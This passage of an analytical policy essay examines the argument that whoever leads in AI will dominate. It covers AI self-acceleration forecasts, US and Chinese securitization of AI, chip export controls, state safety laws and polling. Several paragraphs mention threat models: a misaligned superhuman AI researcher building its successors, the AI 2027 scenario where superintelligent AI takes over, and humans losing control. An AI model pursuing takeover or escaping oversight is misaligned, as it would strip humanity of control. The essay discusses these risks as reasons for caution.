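On this view, having the best model for a few months matters less than how many hospitals, factories and army units can put a good one to use. The Action Plan acknowledges that slow adoption limits the benefits of AI more than any shortage of models does. There is some evidence of this even in software, where adoption has gone furthest. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) summarises a study from October 2026 in which AI coding agents produced more code but not more finished software, because people could not review the code any faster.

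The adoption view, however, assumes that people do the adopting. AI that outperformed experts at nearly every task could review its own code and reorganise a factory, which might greatly shorten the usual delays. Some military uses also need very little adoption. A single agency, for example, could carry out a devastating cyberattack. The history of electricity is therefore strong evidence against the first premise for AI as it is in 2026, but weaker evidence against it for the AI that Aschenbrenner had in mind.

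From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, about as clear a lead as any state has ever had, yet it did not rule the world. The Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe during those years and then tested its own bomb. American leaders had few bombs at first, and they were unwilling to start another world war to keep their monopoly. A lead becomes decisive only if its holder is able and willing to use it in time.

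### How long a lead lasts

Abiri's evidence that leads in AI are short comes mostly from 2024 and early 2025. On Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models' answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. The gap on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024. Both gaps narrowed even though the United States had roughly ten times as much AI computing capacity and, in 2024, attracted $109 billion in private AI investment against China's $9.3 billion.

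Abiri gives several reasons why the money bought so little distance:

- The cost of running a model of a given quality fell 280-fold in about two years, so followers could do more with less.
- Developers released about two-thirds of the foundation models of 2023 openly.
- Researchers change jobs and take their know-how with them. In 2022, 47% of the top AI researchers had done their first degree in China.
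- Export controls pushed Chinese companies to find more efficient methods. DeepSeek matched a leading OpenAI model in January 2025 after a training run that reportedly cost $6 million, though developing the model probably cost far more in total.

These figures are now out of date, and they were always somewhat weaker evidence than they seemed. When two models approach full marks on a test, the gap between their scores closes even if one is much better at harder work. The reasons for diffusion are more durable than the scores, but governments and companies can weaken some of them by publishing less and guarding their work more closely, as Aschenbrenner wanted.

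In December 2026, the strongest public models are American, and the best openly released models, which are Chinese, are some months behind. The true gap between the two countries could be wider or narrower, because companies can keep their best systems private.

Competition within the United States also suggests that a well-funded follower can catch up quickly. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that Google's new model scored 53 on the firm's index of model intelligence in September 2026, level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Google's previous large model had scored 30 and its best small model 41. But Google has far better access to advanced chips than any Chinese company, so its recovery doesn't show that a Chinese laboratory could do the same.

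At the ordinary pace of progress, then, the second premise looks weak, because a lead of some months is real but hardly lasting. Whether such a lead could become decisive depends on how much AI is speeding up its own development.

### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

The best evidence for a large speed-up appeared in autumn 2026. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From these estimates, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was multiplying the pace of progress by about 1.7. They belong to the AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own development during 2027.

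All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this as roughly the point where a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

This was a sudden change. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. As recently as August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) barely changed their forecasts in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Even their most aggressive model then gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November.

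METR's estimate was the biggest single reason for the change, though METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up anywhere from 1.3-fold to threefold. But the forecast also rests on several simpler extrapolations that put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028, including one from Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated.

By contrast, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) reports no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research and development. Some parts of the work were becoming automated, but humans remained involved. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), AI was writing more than 75% of the laboratory's production code, yet about 88% of code changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions.

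In November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. He meant that AI helps researchers design, train and debug its successors. Faisal (2026) notes in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* that he did not claim the process runs on its own.

The report and the interview can be reconciled. If each advance is harder to find than the last, AI could be doing a large share of the work while progress only stays on trend. Kavukcuoglu was also partly explaining a faster launch schedule, with four models in five weeks, and a company can release models faster without speeding up its underlying research. The laboratories may also differ, since METR's estimate was about Anthropic.

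Even a 1.7-fold speed-up would not quickly produce a runaway lead. A laboratory that sustained it while its rival stayed at the historical rate would gain about eight months of ordinary progress each year. That would be a serious advantage, but Aschenbrenner's comparison with Iraq requires a lead of decades. For the lead to grow that large, the speed-up would have to keep increasing and the rival would have to be unable to copy the results.

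Lifland and colleagues expect the speed-up to grow, but they are much less confident that the leader could keep the results to itself. They think that if American companies soon train a superhuman AI researcher, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the model. Their forecast therefore strengthens the first premise but casts doubt on the second, because a country might gain enormous power from AI and lose its exclusive hold on that power within months.

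### One holder, and a hostile one

The third premise is true in the sense that two rivals can't, by definition, each be able to dominate the other. But it is also possible that nobody gains a decisive advantage, as happened with nuclear weapons once both superpowers had enough to retaliate. "Whoever leads will rule" assumes that being ahead is the same as being dominant. In September 2026, Google drew level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one index, and neither company could dominate the other.

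The premise also treats a country as a single competitor. The leading laboratories are companies, and a lead held by Anthropic or Google becomes an American lead only if the government can direct how the company uses it. Whoever leads could also share the technology, since software is easy to copy. Putin promised to give away Russian know-how, though he may not have been sincere.

The fourth premise is the easiest to accept, at least as a claim about ability, because a rival with a decisive strategic advantage could by definition dominate us. It would not necessarily choose to, as American restraint from 1945 to 1949 shows, but few governments would want to depend on a rival's restraint.

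If the claim makes a Chinese lead intolerable to Washington, it should also make an American lead intolerable to Beijing. Abiri quotes China's ambassador to the United Nations, who in 2023 accused "a certain developed country" of seeking technological hegemony. Powell's commitment problem then gives whichever government expects to lose the race a motive to strike first, so pursuing a decisive lead could cause the conflict that the lead was supposed to prevent.

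### What a country gives up for speed

Governments rarely adopt "leading outweighs other goals" in so many words. They adopt particular trade-offs, and Abiri examines the most common one, which he calls the Regulation Sacrifice: giving up safety rules now in order to win, and tidying up afterwards. He argues that it makes sense only if three assumptions all hold:

- **Durable lead:** a burst of speed produces a gap that rivals can't quickly close.
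- **Low drag:** safety rules slow developers down enough to matter, so removing them brings a real gain in speed.
- **Net security benefit:** reaching the frontier first adds more to national security than hasty, lightly regulated deployment takes away.

Abiri rejects the second assumption, arguing that well-designed rules often help innovation by reducing uncertainty about what the law requires. His support for this is weaker than for his claims about diffusion, because much of the research he cites concerns environmental regulation, such as rules for cleaner cars, which is only a loose guide to frontier AI. He may not need such a strong claim, though. If safety testing delays a model by a few weeks, dropping it gains only those weeks, a very small benefit compared with the risk of releasing something dangerous.

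He argues that deregulation weakens security by making cyberattacks and disinformation easier in the near term, spreading the ability to make biological weapons in the medium term, and raising the risk of losing control of advanced AI in the long term. Because rivals gain the same capabilities a few months later, the country accepts lasting risks for a temporary benefit.

Abiri allows that the trade might be rational if a single year of superiority brought decisive benefits, which is what Aschenbrenner expected. Abiri's argument therefore works well against cutting safety rules for an ordinary commercial lead, but the benchmark scores of 2024 do not rule out the tenfold acceleration in AI research that some people expect.

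### If every premise were true

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because the argument leaves out the danger of racing. The winner might build a system that nobody can control, and would then not rule anything. Meyer observed in 2017 that a rapid leap to superintelligence could leave the AI itself in power.

A small example shows how much this matters. Two countries, A and B, can each race or hold back. If both do the same, each has an even chance of leading. If only one races, it has a 0.6 chance. The chance that humans lose control of AI is 0.1 if both hold back and 0.3 if either races. To be as generous as possible to the argument, assume that second place is worth nothing, so that each country cares only about its chance of leading with AI still under control:

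| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0.45 to each | 0.28 to A, 0.42 to B |
| A races | 0.42 to A, 0.28 to B | 0.35 to each |

If B holds back, A does better to hold back too (0.45 against 0.42), even though it cares only about leading. If B races, A does better to race (0.35 against 0.28). Both countries prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race, but each will race if it expects the other to.

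The numbers are invented, and different ones give different results. If a lone racer raised the danger only to 0.2, racing alone would be worth 0.48, and A would be tempted to race even against a rival it trusted. Restraint would then need an agreement that each side could check. If racing added no danger, A should race. The argument therefore needs a fifth premise, that racing itself adds little danger, which the argument's supporters seldom defend.

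Lifland and colleagues think the claim is false, even though they expect AI to accelerate quickly and worry about China. In their view, companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, meaning to make it reliably pursue the goals they intend, and using a misaligned one to build its successors would be extremely dangerous. They call for an industry-wide pause or a substantial slowdown, ideally followed by an international agreement. Their scenario *AI 2027* has one ending in which leaders slow down and another in which they race and superintelligent AI takes over. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* dismisses the scenario as speculative science fiction, but quotes its account of leaders who feel they must keep building or "catastrophically lose to China".

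Supporters of racing can reply that China will race whatever the United States does, which would put both countries in the right-hand column of the table. That reply is reasonable if true, but Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk at Cambridge, challenges it in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). He argues that the US–China race to a decisive strategic advantage is a fiction, and that it is dangerous because believing it can make it true. As the table shows, two governments that would both have held back will both race if each becomes convinced that the other is racing, and each will then see the other's behaviour as proof that it was right.

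*An AI race for strategic advantage* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2018) raised a similar worry before large language models made the subject urgent. It warned that both the rhetoric of a race and a real race could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and raise the risk of conflict. Chatham House (2023), a British think tank, likewise listed the idea that AI development is a race as one of the dominant assumptions that policymakers ought to question. But calling this belief a "fiction" is risky, because once enough officials have acted on it, the race is real, and telling them that it began as a story won't be enough to stop it.

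The evidence best supports the fourth premise, if it is read as a claim about what a dominant rival could do. The first has become more plausible with the signs of acceleration in 2026, though nobody has yet turned a lead in AI into anything like decisive power. The second is doubtful because know-how spreads, and what doesn't spread can be stolen. The third holds only for a degree of dominance that perhaps no country will achieve. Together, the premises give a government good reason to prevent any rival from gaining a decisive advantage. It could do so by staying close to the frontier, by protecting its models from theft, or by agreeing with the rival that neither will seek such an advantage. Putin's remark that a monopoly would be undesirable is closer to what the premises support than his better-known claim that whoever leads in AI will rule the world.

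## How governments and companies made AI a security issue

For AI to become a security issue in Washington or Beijing, people with standing had to make the case to an audience that could act on it, since Putin's remark committed no one there to anything. In the United States, a commission created by Congress, officials of both parties, and technology companies made the case. In China, the central government made it, largely to local officials and companies.

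### How American documents describe AI

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells made the most detailed study of American language about AI. They chose 25 texts from government bodies, technical and scientific organisations, and two news outlets, CNN and *The New York Times*. They labelled passages with 30 codes, such as "risk" and "adversary", and counted how often each appeared. "Security" appeared 1,367 times, "risk" 1,135 times and "threat" only 383 times.

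They mainly compared President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI with a report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up to advise on AI and defence. They also coded a briefing on AI and national security by the Congressional Research Service, which informs members of Congress.

| Share of each document's codings | Biden's order | Commission report | Congressional briefing |
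|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation | 20.32% | 3.34% | Not given |
| Militarization | 1.60% | 10.67% | 43.7% |
| Adversary | Not given | 5.5% | 6.21% |

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that the order mostly treats AI as a risk to manage, whereas the commission treats it as a weapon in a contest with a named enemy. Two of the 25 texts did neither, including a State Department statement from September 2024. The pattern could reflect each body's job, since a defence commission will write about defence. It could also reflect party politics, because most of the threat-based texts date from Donald Trump's first term and most of the risk-based ones from Biden's. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells consider the evidence for the second explanation inconclusive.

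It is also unclear which commission report they coded. Their reference list gives the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's *Interim Report* (2019), but they count 696 references to China. The *Interim Report* has 96 pages, 27 of them bibliography, so it would need more than seven references per page. Its table of contents and about the first nine pages contain six. The commission's final report of March 2021 has 756 pages and could easily contain 696 references, so they probably took at least that figure from it. If they coded the rest from the final report too, the case for party politics is weaker, because the commission published it after Biden took office.

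The study is also limited by its sample of only 25 hand-picked texts, since a few different choices could change the results. It reports no check on whether a second person would have coded the passages the same way. The codes also partly measure subject matter. A briefing about military AI will score high on "militarization" even if it calmly describes what armies are buying. The study is good evidence that American institutions used two different vocabularies before 2025, but it can't show whether anyone accepted the claims.

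### The case made in Washington

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, whose members came from technology companies, universities and the national security field. In its interim report, the commission wrote that the future of American national security and the economy was at stake. The report's first principle was that global leadership in AI is a national security priority.

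The final report was more alarmed in tone. ASIS International's *Council Urges American Investment in AI for Security, Competition, and Regulation* quotes the commission's warning that American technological predominance was "under threat" for the first time since the Second World War and that China could take the lead in AI within a decade.

The commission most wanted to protect predominance, which is closer to rank than to survival. By the standard of the 1998 book, this is a rather weak securitizing move. It may still be worse for bargaining than a stronger one, because two rivals can't both be predominant, even though both can survive.

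According to The Nation's *National Security AI Commission Recommends Ramping Up a Military Tech Race*, the commission proposed an academy for government technologists, modelled on the military academies, and a second National Defense Education Act (Congress passed the first after Sputnik). It also rejected an international ban on autonomous weapons because it did not trust China and Russia to comply, which is what Fearon calls a commitment problem. But Klein reported in the *South China Morning Post* that the commission thought the United States could compete with China without ending joint research or all trade in technology.

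The commission's vice-chair, Robert Work, claimed that both parties agreed on the need to win the technology competition, and later events mostly supported his claim. The Biden administration restricted chip exports to China in October 2022. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which also advises Congress, proposed a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with a roughly human range of abilities. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) cites this proposal alongside the Trump administration's Action Plan, whose title includes "Winning the Race".

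Biden's and Trump's officials disagreed about what winning the AI race meant. Many of Biden's officials thought that whoever built AGI first might dominate permanently, so they tried to deny China the chips needed to build it. Trump's AI adviser David Sacks defined victory as a world that runs on American technology, which is a reason to sell more chips. Another adviser, Sriram Krishnan, called the idea of imminent AGI a distraction. Officials have used the race framing to justify both restricting chip exports and expanding them, so the framing alone doesn't determine policy.

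### What companies wanted

*How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a 2026 investigation by Transformer, traces how companies used the rivalry with China. It begins with Facebook's head, Mark Zuckerberg, testifying to the Senate in 2018 after the Cambridge Analytica privacy scandal. He warned that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors.

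Later campaigns were more organised. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing SB 1047, a California bill that would have made companies safety-test their most powerful models before release. The site carried a warning that the bill would let China take the lead. In 2025 a group funded by Meta ran television and Facebook advertisements about protecting America's edge over China. That August, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched a political fund that raised over $100 million, partly to oppose policies they said would help China gain superiority in AI.

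Other companies wanted government money. In 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up. One official later decided the claim was just a sales pitch. Scale AI, which prepares data for training models, warned Congress that China was outspending the United States on AI, and it won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. Palantir, whose chief executive argued that the choice was between American and Chinese or Russian control of AI, won contracts worth up to $10 billion. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. This does not prove that the warnings won the contracts, because the Pentagon had its own reasons to want AI.

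OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice to the Trump administration on the Action Plan and used it to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data. Abiri argues that such framing turns policy choices with several legitimate answers into yes-or-no questions of national survival, making regulation very hard to defend.

Witnesses warned that American rules would let an unregulated China race ahead, but they also used China's existing regulations as an argument against American ones. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings held in 2023 and 2024, quotes Rijul Gupta, the head of DeepMedia AI, who cautioned senators against adopting the regulations that China had put in place.

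Transformer has an interest in this story. Its article draws on a forthcoming paper co-written with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had already called the race a fiction. Transformer's main funder, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), also funded two think tanks that appear in the story. Transformer discloses this, and the article is still critical of its funder, describing how a network that Open Philanthropy supported helped persuade the Biden administration that AGI could bring lasting dominance.

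### The security case on its merits

A warning can be true even if the company giving it profits from it. China's government announced in 2017 that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030, and its plan called for close integration of civilian and military work. The commission pointed out that the Chinese state already used AI to violate human rights, and that rivals could use it to attack infrastructure, spread disinformation and fight wars. The same chips can train a shopping assistant or a system for choosing targets, so it is hard to sell them for only one purpose.

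Many people who made the case for treating AI as a security issue had no obvious product to sell. WIRED reporting cited by Transformer links the 2022 chip controls to a small group of officials and researchers. One of them, Jason Matheny, had studied existential risk at Oxford and served on the commission.

Motives are hard to separate in other cases. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has argued for tighter export controls because he fears what an authoritarian government could do with powerful AI. Anthropic sells no chips, and controls hold back its Chinese competitors, so sincere fear and commercial interest would both lead it to support them. Nvidia, which sells chips, has called export controls misguided and says America wins by sharing its technology. Leopold Aschenbrenner started an investment fund soon after publishing *Situational Awareness*. The fund now reportedly manages more than $1.5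 billion, though he may simply be investing according to his beliefs.

It is better to judge a security claim by whether the remedy fits the danger than by the motive behind it. If Chinese military AI is the threat, restricting chips and protecting models from theft are sensible responses, but it's much less clear why the threat should require weaker copyright or no safety testing. By this test, the chip controls look like security policy, whether or not they are wise, and much of OpenAI's list looks like ordinary lobbying.

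### How Beijing used security to mobilize its own side

In *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China*, Zeng (2021) argues that Beijing presents AI as a security matter to a mainly domestic audience, in order to mobilize local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. Local governments do much of the work of building China's AI industry, and they compete with each other for growth and investment. By talking about national security, Beijing signals to all four groups that AI matters to the leadership. This language also draws on old anxieties about technological weakness and on the Communist Party's concern for its own hold on power.

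Zeng thinks Beijing's framing of AI as a security issue has worked fairly well at home but could produce an inward-looking, nationalist policy that hurts Chinese companies and undermines the government's hope of leading the field. Foreign governments can also hear what Beijing tells its provinces about AI.

American policy then gave Beijing a stronger case for treating AI as a security issue. According to *China's AI Development Trajectory* (Bartley, 2025), local governments at first read the 2017 plan as permission to pursue their own projects within limits set by the centre. After Washington closed off access to advanced chips, central planners took much tighter control of chips and computing. They had reason to worry, because China had aimed to make 70% of its own semiconductors by 2025 and estimates put the figure at about 30% in 2024. In July 2025, Xi Jinping publicly criticised local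 governments for reckless and uncoordinated investment in strategic industries.

Political scientists call it a security dilemma when the steps each side takes to protect itself look like a threat to the other. *ChatGPT as a security threat* (Zeng, 2025) applies this idea to generative AI, systems that produce text or images. ChatGPT alarmed Beijing because it suggested that China was falling behind and because a foreign chatbot might spread ideas that threatened the Party's ideology. The government responded by regulating generative AI at home while supporting Chinese developers. The success of one of those developers, DeepSeek, then alarmed the Americans.

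Framing AI as a security race also affects people who want restraint. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the White House released its Action Plan in July 2025. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant there pointed to the plan's opening claim about a race for global dominance and said it made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

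### What China's plans ask for

China's plans show little sign that Beijing believes the first country to build AGI would rule the world. The AI+ Initiative, China's broadest national AI strategy, aims to spread AI through industry to support growth and cope with an ageing population, and does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The Five-Year Plan released in March 2026 mentions exploring paths to general AI in one cautious phrase. The government's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. The state has also made no concerted effort to centralize computing power, which a national AGI project would probably need.

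Published plans can't rule out a secret project. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, but they have far less money for it. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, whereas Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Adoption can also harm rivals, since armies can adopt AI too.

Chinese companies also release some of their best models publicly. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) describes the releases of DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K3 as examples of a policy of spreading Chinese AI abroad. Anyone, including the Pentagon, can copy a released model, and Beijing can't recall it. A government that thought national survival depended on a lead in models would be unlikely to allow this. However, *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites a Reuters report that China told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States, so Beijing does guard some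 of its expertise.

*Dual-Axis Policy Entailment* (2026) trained a classifier to judge whether a Chinese policy document broadened or narrowed an earlier one. For AI policy, it found 1,147 expansions and 86 restrictions under Xi, compared with 36 expansions and 10 restrictions under his predecessor, Hu Jintao. Central bodies changed direction far more often than provinces did. These figures show that China has mostly been loosening or extending its AI policies, but they don't show why, and a government can expand a policy in the name of security.

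In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, Singer and Sheehan (2025) explain the mixture. They find that Beijing moves back and forth between control and growth, depending on how strong it thinks China's technology and economy are. Such a trade-off is typical of normal politics.

Public AI services in China must pass security assessments and file their algorithms with the authorities. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), the country's binding AI rules concentrate on the safety of content, while catastrophic risks appear only in documents with no legal force. The content rules treat the regime as the thing to be protected. It is less clear whether they count as exceptional measures, because the Chinese government censored the internet long before ChatGPT and content controls on chatbots are routine by local standards.

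### What each government means by "safety"

American, European and Chinese officials all say they want safe AI. In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) examined whether they mean the same thing. They collected official texts from 2023 to 2025, including the EU's AI Act, Biden's executive order on AI and China's Global AI Governance Initiative. In each set of texts, they recorded which words appeared within 15 words of each other. They scored each pair from −1 to 1, where 0 means the two words appear together as often as chance would predict.

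| | Words most closely linked to "safety" (score) | Guo and Zhang's reading |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Health (0.517), security (0.319) | AI is a product to certify |
| United States | Robustness (0.383), reliability (0.342) | AI is a system to make work well |
| China | Stability (0.242), evaluation or testing (0.226) | AI is infrastructure to keep stable |

Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments regulate different things under the same name, and that technical adjustments can't reconcile their rules.

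The European result is fairly well supported, but the American one is not. "Safety" appears only 26 times in the American texts, compared with 154 in the European ones. Guo and Zhang's window moves one word at a time, so each use of a word is counted in 15 windows. Their tables list exactly 15 windows each for "robustness" and "reliability", which implies that each word appeared only once in all the American texts, probably in the same sentence. The American corpus also includes Biden's order, which Trump has revoked. In Chinese, *anquan* means both safety and security, so its central position in the Chinese network is partly due to the language.

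Their practical warning still holds, since two governments could sign a statement on "AI safety" while one means unreliable software and the other means social unrest. But "impossible" is too strong, because negotiators can define their terms, as American and Soviet delegations did when they had to agree on which weapons to count.

### Chip controls

American controls on chip exports are the best candidate for an exceptional measure. Governments have long restricted sales of weapons, but the rules of October 2022 covered commercial products and cost American companies sales in a very large market. Officials have changed the rules repeatedly since then:

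- In November 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, extended the licence requirement to companies with headquarters in China, wherever they receive the chips. It confirmed in May 2026 that this still applied, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains.
- In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which tightened the controls further. The Trump administration announced on 13 May that it would rescind the rule, two days before it was due to take effect, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*.
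- In January 2026, BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for chips such as Nvidia's H200 and began to judge applications for China case by case. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* lists the conditions, which include testing in the United States and proof that American buyers have enough supply.
- In November 2026, BIS moved to stop Chinese companies from using advanced chips remotely, through data centres in other countries.

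The November rule took effect on the 19th. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres that provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. They also need one to sell these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the customer is American.

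BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. This was unusual. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. The White House may have taken over because it saw an emergency, or because it didn't trust BIS to produce the rule it wanted.

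The chip controls meet most of the criteria for securitization. Officials with the power to act accepted the security claim, adopted the controls and justified them by the threat. Without that claim, chip companies could probably have stopped rules that cost them so much business. The case is weakest on whether officials treat the chips as a matter of national survival. In January 2026 the US government let companies apply to sell China a powerful chip, provided that American customers came first. Governments make such trade-offs over valuable goods, but rarely over things they believe will decide whether the nation survives. The controls are therefore partly securitized, and officials have kept them negotiable enough to become an issue in talks with China.

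### The fight over state laws

The US federal government has left most AI regulation to the states, and *Techno-Federalism* (Wu, 2025) describes its role as limited. Companies that disliked the state laws therefore had to persuade Congress to override them all or stop them one at a time, as they did with California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024.

In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Supporters argued that a patchwork of state rules would slow American companies and help China. Congress often overrides state law, but it usually substitutes a federal standard, and this bill offered almost nothing in its place. In July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Many senators objected on ordinary grounds, such as protecting children, artists or states' rights. The argument about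 China, at least in its stronger versions, was a securitizing move, and the Senate, the audience with the power to approve it, refused. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, which did not require Senate approval.

US states kept passing AI laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois passed the first state law to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). All three laws frame AI as a risk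 that companies must manage through planning, reporting and checks, and this framing doesn't depend on identifying an enemy.

The federal government has been even more lenient. On 29 September 2026, Trump and several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. An executive order signed on the same day as the accord directed federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) notes that the order did not change the legal definition.

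The announcement of the November chip rule refers to "super intelligence (SI) chips" because of the new name. Calling all AI superintelligence could gradually make the stakes sound higher than they are, and it will certainly confuse anyone trying to discuss actual superintelligence. So far, it has not changed what the government does. The administration relies on companies to volunteer for audits, which it would be unlikely to do if it were treating AI as a threat to national survival.

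### How far each country has gone

The answer depends on which part of AI one looks at:

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Partly securitized: sweeping controls, but officials still allow some sales | Partly securitized: the centre has taken control to reduce dependence on foreign supply |
| Building frontier models | Many securitizing moves, but private companies still lead and safety commitments are voluntary | Little sign of securitization: companies publish leading models |
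| What AI systems tell people | Normal politics | Treated as a matter of regime security, through routine censorship and licensing |
| Severe accidents and misuse | Risk framing, mainly in state laws | Risk framing, mainly in documents without legal force |
| Use in the economy | Normal politics, with much talk of a race | Normal politics, with a strong push for adoption |

It is harder to tell whether military AI has been securitized. Armed forces routinely deal with threats to survival, so larger budgets and new weapons are not exceptional by themselves. The commission's refusal to consider a ban on autonomous weapons is better evidence, because it ruled out a settlement in advance. China's plan to integrate civilian and military research also suggests securitization, but a plan for what to build reveals little about what Beijing would refuse to negotiate.

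Neither country has treated AI in general the way the superpowers treated nuclear weapons. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) finds that secrecy and technology controls have not yet reached the level of the nuclear arms race. It also quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh's view that the story of a race to superintelligence comes almost entirely from American-associated actors.

In the United States, the securitization of AI has gone furthest where the fewest people had to be persuaded. A few officials were able to impose chip controls by regulation. The proposed ban on state AI laws needed the Senate's approval, and only one senator voted for it, although its supporters made the same argument about China.

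## Whether the public accepts the race framing

Pollsters have asked American voters about AI competition with China since at least 2018. Most Americans want their country to lead in AI, but most also want strict rules for it, and when pollsters make them choose, more usually pick the rules. The public accepts that leading matters, but not that it justifies giving up ordinary protections.

### How much Americans want to lead

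In spring 2025, the research organisation RAND asked 2,000 American adults how important it was for the United States to be the world leader in AI, from 0 (unimportant) to 10 (critical to the national interest). According to RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 37% answered 10 and 72% answered at least 6. Their concern about China becoming the leader was almost identical, with 38% answering 10 and 72% at least 6.

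The two attitudes seem to have different sources. People who said they were more familiar with AI gave US leadership a higher score, even after RAND adjusted for sex, education and age, but they were no more worried about China. RAND infers that many Americans want the lead because AI looks like an opportunity, while worry about China comes from the wider rivalry. This is plausible, though people who like technology may both learn more about AI and want their country to be good at it.

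RAND goes further and says the public appears to agree that winning the race should be a top national priority. Its question can't show that, because RAND didn't ask about any other priorities. A September 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, covered several. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about 8 in 10 adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China.

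Enthusiasm also looks weaker when survey respondents choose between words instead of numbers. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 43% of adults called US leadership extremely or very important, 34% somewhat important, and 22% not too or not at all important. Republicans (54%) cared more than Democrats (34%), and people over 65 (56%) cared more than people under 30 (26%).

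Pew also found that 36% of Americans think China is ahead in AI, while 12% think the United States is and a third are unsure. If Americans also believed that whoever leads in AI will rule the world, there would probably be something like the alarm that followed Sputnik, and presumably more than 43% would call the lead very important.

### What they would give up for it

In *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, Swartz (2026) describes an April 2026 survey of 2,702 registered voters by Change Research, a firm that polls mainly for Democratic and progressive clients. A majority preferred stricter rules for AI even if that meant potentially ceding the lead to China. Republicans were less supportive than Democrats or independents, but more of them favoured regulation than opposed it. In a similar survey a year earlier, majorities in every party preferred stricter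 rules even if American companies became less competitive. Most of the same voters also wanted to keep America's lead and slow China down.

Many organisations that poll on this question have a stake in the answer:

- The AI Policy Institute campaigns for a more cautious path in AI development. TIME published its June 2024 poll.
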